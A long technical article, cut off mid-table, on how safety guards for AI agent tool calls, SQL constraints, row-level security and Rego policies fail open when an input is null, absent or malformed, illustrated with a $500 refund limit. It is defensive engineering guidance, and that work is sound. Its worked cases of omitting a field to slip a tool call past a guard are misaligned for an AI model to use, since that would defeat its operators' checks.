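# Fail-open behavior when safety checks evaluate undefined or null inputs

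## What a guard decides and what missing input does to it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model writes the name and arguments of a function, such as one that sends an email or refunds an order, and the surrounding program runs it. A guard is a check that runs before an action and can stop it. Operating systems, databases and websites were using guards to control who may read a file or change a record long before AI agents existed.

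A guard sometimes lacks the information it needs to reach a decision. When its check cannot finish or has no answer, the guard fails open if it lets the action proceed and fails closed if it stops the action. Some operators choose to fail open because they would rather keep a service running than interrupt it. A guard can also fail open by accident, when a field that a sensible rule reads is missing and the action goes ahead.

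### From tool call to decision

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. When an agent calls a tool, the guard checks a short message. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a gateway between agents and their tools, and a sample call in its documentation contains the name of a refund tool and three arguments: an order number, an amount of 450 and the reason "Defective product".

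The gateway checks the call against rules in Cedar, a policy language developed by AWS. According to AWS, each rule specifies who is making the request, which action they want, which gateway the call goes through and what further conditions must hold. The conditions can read the call's arguments, and AWS lists no other context for them. A rule can therefore compare the amount the agent wrote with a limit, but it cannot look up what the order cost.

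A policy engine evaluates written rules against a request and returns a decision. The caller is the program that asks for the decision and acts on it. These two jobs can fail separately. AWS's gateway does both, but many systems split them, and then the policy engine can't block anything unless the caller enforces its decision. Arcjet, which sells security checks for applications and agents, offers a service that works this way, in which the developer's code sends a description of the action over the network and gets back ALLOW or DENY.

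According to Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, a policy that lacks a required input returns the status INCOMPLETE, and the direct client returns ALLOW with an error result. The documentation tells developers to block the action if the decision is DENY or if `hasFailedOpen()` returns true. A caller that checks only for DENY will run the tool despite the missing input. Arcjet's ready-made wrappers for agent frameworks have the opposite default, so the same missing input stops the tool from running unless the developer has opted in to running it without a completed check.

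### Absent, null, empty and malformed

"Missing" covers several conditions that software handles differently. The refund call shows them most easily.

| Condition | Arguments in the call | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | `{"orderId": "12345"}` | The field is not there |
| Null | `{"orderId": "12345", "amount": null}` | The field is there, marked as having no value |
| Empty | `{"orderId": "12345", "amount": ""}` | The field holds a string (or list) of length zero |
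| Malformed | `{"orderId": "12345", "amount": "$2,400"}` | The value has the wrong type, or software cannot parse it |

A person would take the first three lines to mean the same thing, but programs often treat them differently. For example, the payment company Stripe lets merchants attach labelled notes, or metadata, to a refund. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, posting an empty string to one of those labels deletes it. Omitting the label from the request leaves it unchanged.

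The differences also affect the repair. A presence test, which checks that a field exists before the program uses its value, catches the absent amount. It may let a null amount through, depending on how the programmer wrote it, because the field does exist. A check that the amount is a number rejects all four lines of the table, provided it treats a missing field as a failure.

### The refund guard, written twice

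Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent a refund tool and wants a guard to stop any refund above $500. A customer asks for a refund on a $2,400 order. The agent calls the tool with the order number but no amount, and the tool defaults to refunding the whole order.

PayPal publishes a set of tools for agents, including a refund tool that takes an optional amount and refunds the full purchase if none is given. One of PayPal's sample prompts for it is a request to process a refund for a given payment, with no amount mentioned. In Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, merchants likewise give an amount only when they want to refund part of a payment. The field can therefore be absent without any attack or malfunction, because a normal request for a full refund omits it.

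The shop can write its limit as a blocking rule, which stops an action when its condition is true, or as a granting rule, which permits an action when its condition is true.

```
Blocking rule:   block if amount > 500      (otherwise proceed)
Granting rule:   allow if amount <= 500     (otherwise refuse)
```

The two versions give different results only when the number is missing, so a reviewer could easily mistake them for the same guard.

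| Amount in the call | Blocking rule | Granting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| 500 | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| 2,400 | Guard stops it | Guard stops it |
| Absent | Refund proceeds, and the shop pays $2,400 | Guard stops it |

The last row follows from how comparisons treat a missing value. Testing whether a missing value is greater than 500, or at most 500, does not give true. The actual result depends on the language. SQL, the standard database language, gives a third truth value, while other languages give false, no value at all, or an error. Because a rule takes effect only when its condition is true, neither the blocking rule nor the granting rule applies, and the guard does whatever it does by default.

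In some cases, a granting rule permits an action even though input is missing. Some programming languages convert null to zero before comparing, so the condition becomes "0 is at most 500", which is true, and the guard permits the refund. An empty list can have a similar effect. A rule that allows a refund if every item in the order is returnable will allow it when the list of items is empty, because a statement about all members of an empty set is true by a convention of logic called vacuous truth.

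Teams also mix the two kinds of rule. Xebia, a consultancy, published two Cedar rules for an expense tool, one that permits amounts under 50 and one that forbids amounts of 50 or more. If the amount is missing, neither condition is true, and the expense is refused because Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. Only the permitting rule protects against a missing amount.

Suppose the shop writes a broader grant, "the support agent may use the refund tool", and puts the limit in a blocking rule. Most people would describe the policy this way, as "agents may give refunds, except above $500". The broad grant covers the call with no amount and the blocking rule does not apply, so the shop pays $2,400 even though its policy engine refuses by default.

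### Default deny and failing closed

That last case is why default deny and failing closed should be distinguished, though security writing often conflates them. Under default deny, the guard refuses a request unless some rule grants it, which presumes that the engine finished evaluating all the rules. Failing closed means refusing the request when the check did not finish or returned no answer.

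The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has separate sections on denying by default when a request matches no rule and on exiting safely when the check itself fails. OWASP lists a numbered requirement for each in version 4 of its verification standard, and the second explicitly covers exceptions. In a developer checklist, OWASP goes further and tells developers to make applications deny all access if they cannot read their security configuration.

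A guard can have either protection without the other. Suppose the granting version of the refund rule runs on a policy engine that denies by default, and the caller reaches the engine over a network. If the connection times out and the caller treats a timeout as permission, the refund goes through regardless of the rule. The blocking version can fail even when the caller stops the action on any error. In a language where comparing a missing amount gives false, the comparison raises no error, so the guard finishes normally and wrongly allows the refund.

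Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, can have both. In Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, the framework evaluates Cedar rules before every tool call and blocks any call that no rule permits. It also denies every tool, however the rules are written, if it cannot establish which user the agent is acting for. This second measure would not make the broad grant in the refund example safe, because the user is known and only the amount is missing.

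### Fail-safe defaults and the present classification

The preference for rules that grant access goes back at least to 1965, when E. Glaser suggested it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited him and made it one of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." One of their two reasons was that designers of a large system will fail to think some objects through properly, and those objects are safer if nobody has access until someone grants it.

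The other reason is that mistakes are easier to notice in a mechanism that grants permission. They tend to cause refusals, and someone who needed the access soon complains. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which nobody has reason to report in normal use.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a mistake of the first kind in its refund example. It sets the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500. The guard therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, and the first employee who needs one will notice the error. If the shop had instead meant to block refunds of $500 and up, and had written a rule blocking only amounts above 500, that rule would let every refund of exactly $500 through. A missing amount causes the same problem with more money at stake, because the refund is refused under the granting rule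 but goes through under the blocking rule.

This argument assumes that someone notices the refusal and can trace it to the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. But they wrote that this one applies to a protection mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance, and the implementation would include how the code handles a missing field.

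The modern catalogue entry is *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". It belongs to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities, hosted by the American nonprofit MITRE. The entry cites the 1975 paper. It describes a product whose "design requires it to fall back to a state that is less secure" than the alternatives when an error or failure occurs, and attributes this to a wish to "fail functional" and so save on administration and support.

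Arcjet's direct client, which returns ALLOW when it cannot complete a check, fits that wording closely. The refund guard fits it less well, because nobody designed a fallback and the blocking rule may have run without an error. MITRE acknowledges part of this gap in a note saying that most publicly reported cases come from mistakes in implementation, not design. CWE-234, "Failure to Handle Missing Parameter", is a narrower entry and arguably a better label for an absent amount.

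The same note remarks that public examples were few as of January 2008. GCVE's *CWE-636* page, part of a public vulnerability database, now lists 129. Among them is a 2026 notice about OpenClaw, an agent program whose connection to the chat service Mattermost could fall open when the type of channel was missing. (The notice has since been withdrawn, as a duplicate of another on the same flaw.)

CWE-636 and CWE-234 both belong to "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", the tenth category in the current (2025) edition of the OWASP Top 10, the foundation's list of the most critical security risks for web applications. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a guide from a company that sells login software, describes the category as new in that edition and divides it into failures to prevent an unusual situation, to detect it, and to respond to it safely. In the refund example, the shop could prevent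 a missing amount by making the field required, the guard could detect one by testing for it, and the caller could respond safely by stopping the call when the test fails.

The category is broad, so we learn little about a flaw from knowing that it belongs there. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including division by zero and error messages that reveal sensitive information, neither of which necessarily lets anyone past a guard. MITRE forbids analysts to file individual vulnerabilities under the category and asks them to choose a specific weakness instead.

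A check that nobody wrote is a different fault. Saltzer and Schroeder covered it under another principle, "complete mediation", which requires an authority check on every access to every object. Such a gap is easy to leave with PayPal's tools, which include one for refunds and another that accepts a customer's dispute and resolves it in the buyer's favour. The dispute tool takes the dispute's number but no amount. A shop that guards only refunds leaves the dispute tool unguarded, and no change to the refund rule will fix that.

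A missing check and a guard that fails open can look alike from outside, since in both cases the action goes ahead and no rule denies it. Arcjet's service helps to tell them apart by returning a separate status, NOT_CONFIGURED, when no published policy matches the label on a request, which can happen because a developer mistyped the label. Finding missing checks requires a list of every tool the agent can call and the guard for each one. To find a guard that fails open, someone has to remove one field from a request it checks and see whether the tool still runs.

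## Three-valued logic and SQL NULL

If the shop keeps its refund requests in a SQL database, omitting the amount from a request can stop the refund or let it through, depending on which part of SQL enforces the $500 limit. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, and most comparisons with NULL evaluate to unknown, a third truth value beside true and false. Filters, table constraints, program code and access policies don't all handle an unknown result the same way.

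### Where the third value comes from

Edgar Codd devised the relational model, the theory behind SQL databases. According to Redgate's *SQL and the Snare of Three-Valued Logic*, an article from a maker of database tools, he put NULL into the model as a placeholder for a value, and Chris Date, for a time his business partner, opposed it. A placeholder has no size, so "is it above 500?" has no true or false answer. SQL gives the answer unknown, and combines it with true and false by the rules of the logician Stephen Kleene's "strong logic of indeterminacy", the name used in *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020). Libkin and Peterfreund (2023), in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic*, set out those rules as truth tables:

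| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Swapping A and B does not change the result of AND or OR, so six rows cover every case. Unknown AND false is false because an AND with any false operand is false. Unknown AND true is unknown because the result depends on the unknown operand. Unknown is a truth value that AND, OR and NOT can accept and return, unlike undefined in the policy language Rego, which is the absence of a value.

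When the amount is NULL, every way of writing the refund limit gives the same result:

```
amount > 500                     NULL > 500            unknown
NOT (amount > 500)               NOT unknown           unknown
amount <= 500                    NULL <= 500           unknown
amount > 500 OR amount <= 500    unknown OR unknown    unknown
```

The last line looks wrong because any actual number is either above 500 or not, but Kleene's rules combine two truth values at a time, regardless of whether both came from the same amount. If a bookkeeper runs one query for refunds above $500 and another for refunds of $500 or less, the refund with no amount will therefore appear in neither list. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) counts this among the natural equivalences that NULL breaks.

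Arithmetic on NULL also produces NULL, as in Libkin and Peterfreund's example of NULL + 2. If the shop compares `amount + shipping` with its limit and the shipping cost is missing, the comparison is unknown even when the amount is $2,400. A missing value in a secondary field can therefore disable the guard.

### One limit in four constructs

A WHERE clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Whether this protects the shop depends on how the payment job uses those rows. If the job pays only the refunds selected by `WHERE amount <= 500`, it won't pay a refund whose amount is NULL. If it instead pays every refund except those put on hold by a query with `WHERE amount > 500`, the refund with the NULL amount isn't put on hold, and the job pays it.

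A CHECK constraint is a condition that the database tests whenever someone adds or changes a row in a table. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a row satisfies the constraint if the condition is true or null (unknown). `CHECK (amount <= 500)` therefore accepts a refund with no amount. The constraint appears to allow only rows that meet the condition, but it blocks only rows for which the condition is false.

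This surprises people. In a 2020 PostgreSQL mailing list post titled "Check constraints do not seem to be working!!!", Jitendra Loyal reported that two rows containing NULL had passed two constraints. Samokhvalov (2020) replied by quoting the documentation.

PostgreSQL once rejected rows whose check constraint evaluated to NULL. In the mailing-list thread *check contraints incorrectly reject "null"*, Don Baccus called this a bug, citing Date's account of the rule and the behaviour of Oracle's database, and Tom Lane added the wording of the SQL92 standard. PostgreSQL now accepts such rows, which makes sense for optional data. Its own example is a product table whose constraint requires the discounted price to be below the full price. A product with no discount has NULL there, and rejecting it would be a nuisance. A refund limit needs to reject NULL, because the tool pays out the whole order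 when the amount is missing.

When a constraint has several parts, a NULL can disable one part and leave the others working. Vaczi's *BUG #8141* reported an apparent inconsistency in PostgreSQL. With the constraint `CHECK (col >= 1 AND id < 20)`, the database accepted a row with `id` 1 and `col` NULL but refused one with `id` 21 and `col` NULL. Both results follow from Kleene's table, because unknown AND true is unknown, which a CHECK accepts, while unknown AND false is false, which it rejects. A developer who tested only the second row might conclude that the constraint handles NULL safely.

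Databases can also run small programs, and a guard in one of them often takes the form "if the amount is above 500, raise an error". If the amount is NULL, the condition is unknown and the guard does not raise the error. Pinc, in *Documentation clairification?, CHECK constraints*, recalled that unknown always skips the THEN branch. It is safer to put the payment in the THEN branch, under the condition `amount <= 500`, and the error in the ELSE branch, which runs when the condition is false or unknown.

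PostgreSQL's row-level security lets an administrator attach policies to a table that decide which rows each user may see or change. A policy has up to two conditions. USING applies to rows already in the table, and WITH CHECK applies to rows that a user is trying to add or change. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, a USING condition that comes out false or null hides the row, and a WITH CHECK condition that comes out false or null raises an error. If row security is on and nobody has written a policy, PostgreSQL applies default deny, so no rows are visible or open to change. (The table's owner is normally exempt.)

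| Construct | The refund limit | What happens when the amount is NULL | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHERE, selecting refunds to pay | `WHERE amount <= 500` | The query drops the row, and the shop does not pay | Libkin and Peterfreund |
| CHECK constraint | `CHECK (amount <= 500)` | The table accepts the row | PostgreSQL |
| IF that raises an error | `IF amount > 500 THEN RAISE EXCEPTION` | No error, and the refund proceeds | Pinc |
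| Row-level security, existing row | `USING (amount <= 500)` | The database hides the row | PostgreSQL |
| Row-level security, new row | `WITH CHECK (amount <= 500)` | The database rejects the row with an error | PostgreSQL |

The second and last rows have the same condition and nearly the same keyword, but opposite results. A developer who moves the limit from a policy into a table constraint, perhaps because a constraint also applies to the table's owner, would allow null amounts even with the same condition. Rewriting `amount <= 500` as `NOT (amount > 500)` wouldn't help, because both are unknown when `amount` is null.

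### Signed-out users in Supabase

The missing value in an access policy is often the user. Supabase, a hosting service built on PostgreSQL, relies on row-level security to control what websites and apps can read directly from the database. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares a policy to a WHERE clause added to every query. Its standard example lets people see only their own to-do items:

```
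USING (auth.uid() = user_id)
```

The function `auth.uid()` returns the identity of the person making the request, or NULL if the request has no access token or the session has expired. Supabase says that the policy then "will silently fail" because `null = user_id` "is always false in SQL". Under Kleene's tables the comparison is unknown rather than false, but USING hides the row in either case, so a signed-out visitor sees an empty list instead of an error.

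The difference begins to matter when a policy contains NOT. Take a site on which users may review any article except their own:

```
USING (NOT (auth.uid() = author_id))
```

For a signed-out visitor, the comparison is unknown. NOT leaves it unknown, so PostgreSQL hides the article. If the comparison were false, NOT would make it true and the visitor would see every article.

Supabase recommends an explicit presence test, to avoid confusion and show the author's intention:

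```
USING (auth.uid() IS NOT NULL AND auth.uid() = user_id)
```

`IS NOT NULL` always gives true or false, so for a signed-out visitor the condition is now false AND unknown, which is false, and the to-do list stays hidden as before. But if a developer puts this expression into a helper function called `is_owner` and later writes the review policy as `NOT is_owner(author_id)`, the helper returns false for a signed-out visitor, `NOT` turns that into true, and the articles become visible. The presence test has to stand outside the negation, as in `auth.uid() IS NOT NULL AND NOT (auth.uid() = author_id)`.

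Supabase has a second protection that doesn't depend on truth values. Each request runs under a database role, `anon` for signed-out visitors and `authenticated` for signed-in ones, and Supabase tells developers to name the role in every policy. If a policy specifies `TO authenticated`, PostgreSQL never evaluates its condition for signed-out visitors. Developers should also revoke the table privileges that signed-out visitors don't need, because on existing projects Supabase gives the `anon` role full read and write privileges on each new table in the public schema. A request without the necessary privilege fails with an error before any policy runs.

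### Membership tests and blocklists

Guards often look someone up in a list. Suppose the shop keeps a blocklist of customers who may not receive automatic refunds, and its payment job selects requests `WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM blocklist)`. The blocklist contains customers 17 and 42 and one row in which somebody left the customer number NULL. SQL treats IN as a chain of equality tests joined by OR, and NOT IN reverses the result:

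```
Customer 42:  NOT (42 = 17 OR 42 = 42 OR 42 = NULL)
              NOT (false   OR true    OR unknown)  =  NOT true     =  false

Customer 8:   NOT (8 = 17  OR 8 = 42  OR 8 = NULL)
              NOT (false   OR false   OR unknown)  =  NOT unknown  =  unknown
```

The WHERE clause drops both customers and would drop any other. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) gives the general rule that a NOT IN query returns nothing whenever the list contains a NULL. The guard fails closed, but it stops every refund in the shop.

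The same NULL has the opposite effect if the list is an allowlist and the guard is an IF, as in `IF customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM approved) THEN RAISE EXCEPTION`. The condition is false for an approved customer and, because of the NULL in the list, unknown for anyone else. Neither result raises the exception, so one row with a NULL `customer_id` disables the guard for everyone.

Programmers who have been bitten by NOT IN often replace it with NOT EXISTS, which asks whether a search comes back empty:

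```
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM blocklist b
                  WHERE b.customer_id = request.customer_id)
```

This version handles the incomplete row in the blocklist, since that row never matches. It fails when the request has no customer number, perhaps because the buyer checked out as a guest. Every comparison in the subquery is then unknown, so the inner WHERE drops every row and the subquery returns nothing. NOT EXISTS is therefore true and the refund goes through, even for a blocked customer who returns as a guest.

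Unlike IN, EXISTS never returns unknown. It checks whether the inner WHERE kept any rows, and WHERE drops rows whose condition is unknown, so NOT EXISTS can return true even when the inner condition was unknown. That also makes it a hazard in row-level security, which denies access when a policy condition is unknown but allows it when the condition is true.

According to Libkin and Peterfreund, textbooks and courses regularly present NOT IN and NOT EXISTS as equivalent. Aref and colleagues compare the two with EXCEPT, which subtracts one table from another. In their example, the first table contains 1 and NULL, and the table subtracted from it contains only NULL.

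| Query | Rows returned |
|---|---|
| `NOT IN` | None |
| `NOT EXISTS` | 1 and NULL |
| `EXCEPT` | 1 |

EXCEPT gives a third answer because SQL's set operations treat one NULL as equal to another.

*Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* shows how to make NOT EXISTS reproduce NOT IN by adding explicit tests for NULL on both sides of the comparison. A guard needs only the test on the request's value. The condition `request.customer_id IS NOT NULL AND NOT EXISTS (...)` rejects the guest, whose customer ID is NULL, and still lets ordinary customers through when a blocklist row has no customer ID.

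Row-level security can also reintroduce the fault. If the blocklist has its own policies and the guard reads it under a signed-out role, PostgreSQL may hide every row. The search then returns nothing for any customer, so NOT EXISTS is true and the guard permits them all. Hiding the rows correctly protects the blocklist's privacy when identity is missing, but it gives the guard the same result as an empty blocklist.

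### NOT NULL, IS DISTINCT FROM and COALESCE

The simplest repair is to declare the column NOT NULL, so that the database rejects any row without a value. The PostgreSQL documentation recommends this for CHECK constraints that accept NULL. In the refund table, requests that used to omit the amount must then include the full order amount, so that the check can compare it with the limit.

A NOT NULL constraint applies only to stored columns. A function such as `auth.uid()` can still return NULL, and a LEFT JOIN of two tables fills in NULL wherever the second has no matching row. A query that joins refunds to orders this way can therefore produce a NULL order total even if the order table forbids one.

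SQL's `IS DISTINCT FROM` works like "not equal", except that it always gives true or false. It treats a NULL as distinct from any ordinary value but not from another NULL. For example, a shop could use it to block a refund if the person asking is not the person who placed the order.

| Person asking | Person who ordered | `asker <> buyer` | `asker IS DISTINCT FROM buyer` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | false, refund proceeds | false, refund proceeds |
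| 8 | 17 | true, guard stops it | true, guard stops it |
| NULL | 17 | unknown, refund proceeds | true, guard stops it |
| NULL | NULL | unknown, refund proceeds | false, refund proceeds |

The repair works in the third row but not in the fourth, where an unidentified person asks for a refund on an order with no recorded buyer. The corresponding mistake in a Supabase policy would be `auth.uid() IS NOT DISTINCT FROM user_id`, which shows signed-out visitors every row without an owner. Such rows can exist in Supabase's sample profiles table, where the `user_id` column references the users table but is not declared NOT NULL. A plain equals sign is safer in that policy, because comparing two NULLs with it gives unknown and PostgreSQL hides the row.

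`IS DISTINCT FROM` also has no counterpart for "greater than", so it can't repair the refund limit. COALESCE can. It takes a list of values and returns the first that is not NULL, which lets the author of a guard say what a missing amount should count as. Everything then depends on the substitute:

| Condition that blocks the refund | Amount is NULL, order total is $2,400 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
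| `amount > 500` | unknown | Refund proceeds |
| `COALESCE(amount, 0) > 500` | 0 > 500, false | Refund proceeds |
| `COALESCE(amount, order_total) > 500` | 2,400 > 500, true | Guard stops it |
| `COALESCE(amount > 500, true)` | true | Guard stops it |

Using COALESCE to replace a NULL amount with zero leaves the fault in place, and it does more damage in a granting rule. `WHERE amount <= 500` fails closed because it excludes a refund with no amount, whereas `WHERE COALESCE(amount, 0) <= 500` fails open because it selects that refund for payment. Zero is a tempting default because it stops the NULL from disrupting later sums, and a reviewer may take the COALESCE as evidence that someone has dealt with missing amounts.

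The order total is the most accurate substitute for a NULL amount because it is what the tool would pay, and it still lets small full refunds through. But if the order total is also NULL, the comparison is unknown again. The version in the last row avoids this by supplying a default for the comparison's result instead of the amount. The equivalent for a CHECK constraint is `COALESCE(amount <= 500, false)`.

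### The case for dropping the third value

Some database theorists would rather remove the truth value unknown from SQL than teach people to work around it. The idea is nearly as old as SQL. QUEL, a query language that appeared with the Ingres database in 1976, handled NULL using only true and false. Libkin and Peterfreund propose a version of SQL that does the same. Their basic rule makes any comparison involving NULL false. A WHERE clause already treats unknown as false, but only after evaluating the whole condition, whereas the proposal does so at each comparison.

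Libkin and Peterfreund prove that switching from three-valued to two-valued logic does not change what SQL can express. Anyone can translate a query from either version into the other, and the length of the translation is at most proportional to that of the original. Most queries would not need translating. Of the 121 queries in two standard database performance benchmarks, 120 meet a condition that guarantees the same answer under both logics. Libkin and Peterfreund think this is partly because experienced programmers wrote the queries and knew how to avoid the problems nulls cause.

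Libkin and Peterfreund also surveyed 57 people, of whom 81% were practitioners and the rest academics. Respondents preferred the two-valued answer by about three to one where the two logics gave different query results. They also favored two-valued logic, by 60% to 40%, on whether certain pairs of queries should be equivalent. On a question about a foreign key, a constraint that ties a row to one in another table, they split almost evenly between the two logics and "don't know". Libkin and Peterfreund present the survey as preliminary, and it covered what people expect from a query, not what a guard should do when its input is missing.

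The proposal would both help and hurt guards. It would remove the conflict between WHERE and CHECK, which Aref and colleagues list among its benefits, but it would also make negated comparisons with NULL true. If `amount > 500` is false for a NULL amount, then `NOT (amount > 500)` is true. The table below applies the basic rule to the guards discussed so far. It assumes that the rule would extend to constraints, although the formal results are about queries.

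| Guard, with its input NULL | SQL today | Two-valued SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Pay `WHERE amount <= 500` | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay `WHERE NOT (amount > 500)` | Refuses | Pays |
| `CHECK (amount <= 500)` | Accepts the row | Rejects the row |
| `CHECK (NOT (amount > 500))` | Accepts the row | Accepts the row |
| `IF amount > 500 THEN RAISE EXCEPTION` | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Pay `WHERE customer_id NOT IN` the blocklist | Refuses | Pays |

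Libkin and Peterfreund's own translation of a NOT IN query into today's SQL shows the behavior in the last row explicitly, since it begins by accepting any row whose value is NULL. Under two-valued SQL, an incomplete row in the blocklist would no longer stop every refund, but a guest with no customer number would get a refund. Today, negated conditions in WHERE clauses and row-level security reject a row when they evaluate to unknown, and two-valued SQL would remove that safeguard. In return, constraints that state what they permit would begin to reject missing values, so optional fields such as the discounted price would need an explicit exception.

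A second version of the proposal makes NULL equal to NULL, so comparisons that include equality are true when both sides are NULL. According to *No More Nulls!* (2023), it is unclear whether this reading brings further complications. It would for access policies, because `auth.uid() = user_id` would become true for a signed-out visitor and a row with no owner, the same exposure that `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM` causes today.

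Aref and colleagues want to abolish NULL. They cite a survey of practitioners that identified 23 uses of it, among them "does not apply", "exists but not known" and a fixed value that someone chose not to record. A missing refund amount is close to the last use, because the shop's tool treats it as the whole order while SQL's logic treats it as unknown. They would instead give every optional field its own table. The shop would have one table of refunds and another that pairs refund numbers with amounts, and a refund with no stated amount would have no row in the second table.

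That removes the unknown truth value from the language, but whoever writes the guard still has to choose between a rule that grants refunds and a rule that blocks them. A refund with no row is refused under the granting rule and paid under the blocking rule.

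## Undefined values in Rego

In Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), an expression that refers to a missing field has no result, rather than a third truth value. Applying `not` to that expression can give true, whereas applying `NOT` to unknown in SQL gives unknown.

OPA is open source. Programs query it over HTTP or embed it as a library. The caller describes the request in JSON, the format of the refund calls shown earlier, and the rules read it as `input`, so the amount of a refund is `input.amount`.

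### How a rule yields nothing

In Rego, the granting version of the refund limit might look like this:

```rego
allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

The part in braces is the rule's body, a list of expressions joined by AND. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* suggests reading a rule as "rule-name IS value IF body", with true as the value if the author doesn't give one. When the agent requests a refund with no amount, evaluation goes as follows:

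1. OPA looks up `input.action`, finds "refund", and the first expression is true.
2. It looks up `input.amount` and finds no such field, so the reference is undefined.
3. The comparison refers to an undefined value, so it is undefined too.
4. The body as a whole is not true, so the rule yields no value, and `allow` is undefined.

Anything that refers to an undefined value is also undefined. In the documentation's example, a rule `v` is undefined because its condition, `"hello" == "world"`, never holds. A second rule, which applies if `v != true`, is also undefined, although most programmers would expect `v != true` to hold when `v` isn't true.

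Unlike undefined, false and null are ordinary JSON values that a policy can store, compare and return. The Stack Overflow thread *in rego why is every never false* explains that a policy can't refer to undefined as a value, but that undefined and false both stop a rule when they occur in its body. Null is more dangerous because comparing it with another value produces a result.

### Null, strings and numbers

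Rego's `>` and `<=` accept values of any type. According to Open Policy Agent's *package ast*, the reference for part of OPA's source code, null sorts below booleans, booleans below numbers, and numbers below strings. Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, a separate interpreter for Rego, uses the same order and also returns undefined if either side is undefined. Applied to the refund limit, with the blocking rule paying unless `input.amount > 500` is true, this gives:

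| Amount in the call | `input.amount > 500` | `input.amount <= 500` | Blocking rule | Granting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | undefined | undefined | Refund proceeds | Guard stops it |
| `null` | false | true | Refund proceeds | Refund proceeds |
| `""` | true | false | Guard stops it | Guard stops it |
| `"$2,400"` | true | false | Guard stops it | Guard stops it |

If the refund tool treats null like an absent amount, both versions pay out the full $2,400. The granting rule was safe in SQL but fails open in Rego because Rego treats null as less than 500.

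A minimum check has the opposite weakness. Suppose the shop gives automatic refunds only to customers whose accounts are at least 30 days old, and checks this with `input.account_age_days >= 30`. Null fails that test, but every string passes it, including `"2"` and the empty string.

OPA's compiler catches few of these mistakes. It rejects `1 == "1"` because a number can never equal a string. But according to Open Policy Agent's *match error*, it won't report a comparison with a value from `input` unless it has a schema, which describes the expected fields and types. The policy author can add `is_number(input.amount)` to the granting rule. That expression is false for null and strings, and undefined when the amount is absent, so the rule grants nothing in these cases.

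### What the default covers

OPA policies often begin with this line:

```rego
default allow := false
```

The statement `default allow := false` gives `allow` the value false when every other rule named `allow` is undefined. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends the `default` keyword for policies that deny by default. In its example, the rules read the fields `admin` and `user`. The input contains neither, so the decision is false instead of undefined.

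The default has no effect if some `allow` rule succeeds, which can happen precisely because the amount is missing. Suppose the shop wants its guard to give reasons for each refusal, so it collects them in a set called `deny` and permits the refund if the set is empty:

```rego
default allow := false

deny contains "refund above $500" if input.amount > 500

allow if count(deny) == 0
```

When the amount is missing, the comparison is undefined and the `deny` rule adds nothing to the set. The set is still defined but empty, so `count(deny)` is 0, the condition is true, and `allow` is true. OPA doesn't use the default, and the shop pays $2,400.

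This is another broad grant with an exception, but it looks safer because its first line denies by default. A test with an amount of 2,400 would not reveal the problem, because the set would contain a reason and the default denial would apply.

A missing field can also empty the set when it has nothing to do with the limit. Suppose the shop makes the message more helpful by naming the customer:

```rego
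deny contains sprintf("refund of %v for %v is above $500",
    [input.amount, input.customer.name]) if input.amount > 500
```

A request for $2,400 without a customer name now goes through. The comparison is true, but `sprintf`, which builds the message, has an undefined argument, so the rule adds nothing to `deny`. Open Policy Agent describes the same problem using the example of a missing username, and recommends string interpolation instead. Writing the message as `$"refund for {input.customer.name}"` inserts the text `<undefined>` for the missing name, so the rule still denies the request.

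Default values for functions have a similar gap. One of the keyword examples has a function `max_amount` that looks up a spending limit for the user's role and returns 1,000 if it finds none. If the request has no role, the function doesn't return 1,000, because OPA evaluates the arguments first and never calls the function if one is undefined. The example's rule, `allow if input.amount <= max_amount(data.overrides, input.role)`, then refuses the request, but a blocking rule that used `>` would not enforce the limit.

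### Negation as failure

The shop also wants to refuse automatic refunds to customers it has flagged for abuse:

```rego
allow if {
    is_number(input.amount)
    input.amount <= 500
    not input.customer.flagged
}
```

If the request doesn't contain the `flagged` field, the reference is undefined, so `not` succeeds and the guard permits the refund. Logicians call this negation as failure, meaning `not X` holds when the system fails to establish X, whether X is false or unknown.

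Rego was inspired by Datalog, an older language for querying databases of facts. Treating a missing fact as false makes sense there, because if a table lists every flagged customer, a customer who isn't in it isn't flagged. But the input to a guard may be incomplete. The field may be missing because the customer is in good standing, or because the program that builds the request timed out while fetching the customer's record.

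The documentation describes `not` in its simplest use as equivalent to reversing the operator, and for a value that exists it is. When the field is absent, the choice between them decides the outcome:

| Condition in the `allow` rule | `flagged` is true | `flagged` is false | `flagged` is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
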